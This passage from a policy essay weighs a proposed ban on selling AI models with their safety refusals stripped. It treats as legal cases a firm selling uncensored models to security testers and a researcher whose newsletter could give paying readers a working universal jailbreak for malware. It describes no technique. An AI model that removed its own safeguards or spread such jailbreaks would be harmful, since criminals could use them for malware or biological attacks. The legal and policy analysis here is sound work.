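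A firm that sells a model with its refusals removed to network security testers could comply with the ban by checking its customers and restoring the refusals on biological weapons, since testers don't need help with those. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos 5. Audit logs would help the firm spot misuse, but keeping logs that nobody reads wouldn't count as checking. The firm would reasonably complain that customers who fail the check can download a similar model for free.

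**The researcher** charges $10 a month for a newsletter on weaknesses in AI models. The draft plainly allows an issue that explains a weakness after the developer has fixed it. The hard case is an issue that gives paying readers a working universal jailbreak for malware on the day the researcher finds it. A should-know standard could make that issue illegal, because the researcher might well expect one or two of 2,000 readers to misuse the jailbreak, but the intent rule protects it.

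That is a real drawback, since criminals can subscribe too. But the opposite rule would let the government punish a journalist for what a stranger did with an article. Congress could reduce the danger by fully protecting anyone who tells the developer first and waits, say, 30 days before publishing.

### The case against a new ban

**The ban would put researchers off.** Researchers decide what to study before any court rules on an exemption, and a university lawyer may advise against anything that looks risky. The intent rule for text, the exemption and the ban on developers' lawsuits should calm most of these fears, but not all. In the Copyright Office's examples, the companies themselves were often the obstacle, so researchers might gain more from protected accounts than they lost from the ban. Congress could pair the two by requiring large developers to offer HackerOne's terms or similar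 ones.

**It would help large AI companies.** Uncensored open-weight models compete with the big developers' products, and vetting customers is easier for a company with a legal department. This objection would be fair if the ban enforced every company policy, but the draft covers only the listed harms, treats a start-up's safeguards like OpenAI's, and gives developers no right to sue. Small sellers could avoid most of the paperwork by keeping the relevant refusals in place. They would still have to pay for testing, so the government should offer a standard test cheaply.

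**It would miss the worst sellers.** This objection is harder to answer. A registered firm that cares about its reputation would obey the ban, but a pseudonymous seller on a Russian-language forum would ignore it. Developers can already close that seller's accounts. The draft would add orders against hosts and payment companies, and a clear offence for any operator who turns out to live within reach of prosecution. These gains are modest, and a government with few investigators might reasonably assign them to other work.

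One view is that the law should leave tools alone because punishing the people who do damage with them is enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the case of a criminal user straightforward, since ordinary criminal law already covers it. Others would extend liability to makers. Senators from both parties want both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

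Liability for harm could still fail to reach the seller. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains, a developer can argue that it built in safeguards and never intended the crime, and product liability law generally excuses makers when someone else has substantially altered the product. The user may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify. The seller who profited from removing the safeguard could escape liability unless a prosecutor proved that they intended to help with that particular crime.

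Punishing misuse after it happens is tolerable in most cases. Police can investigate a fraud, and a court can order the money repaid. But it is a poor answer to a biological attack, which no punishment could undo. This difference is a good reason to keep the ban's list of harms short and leave out fraud and most everyday crime.
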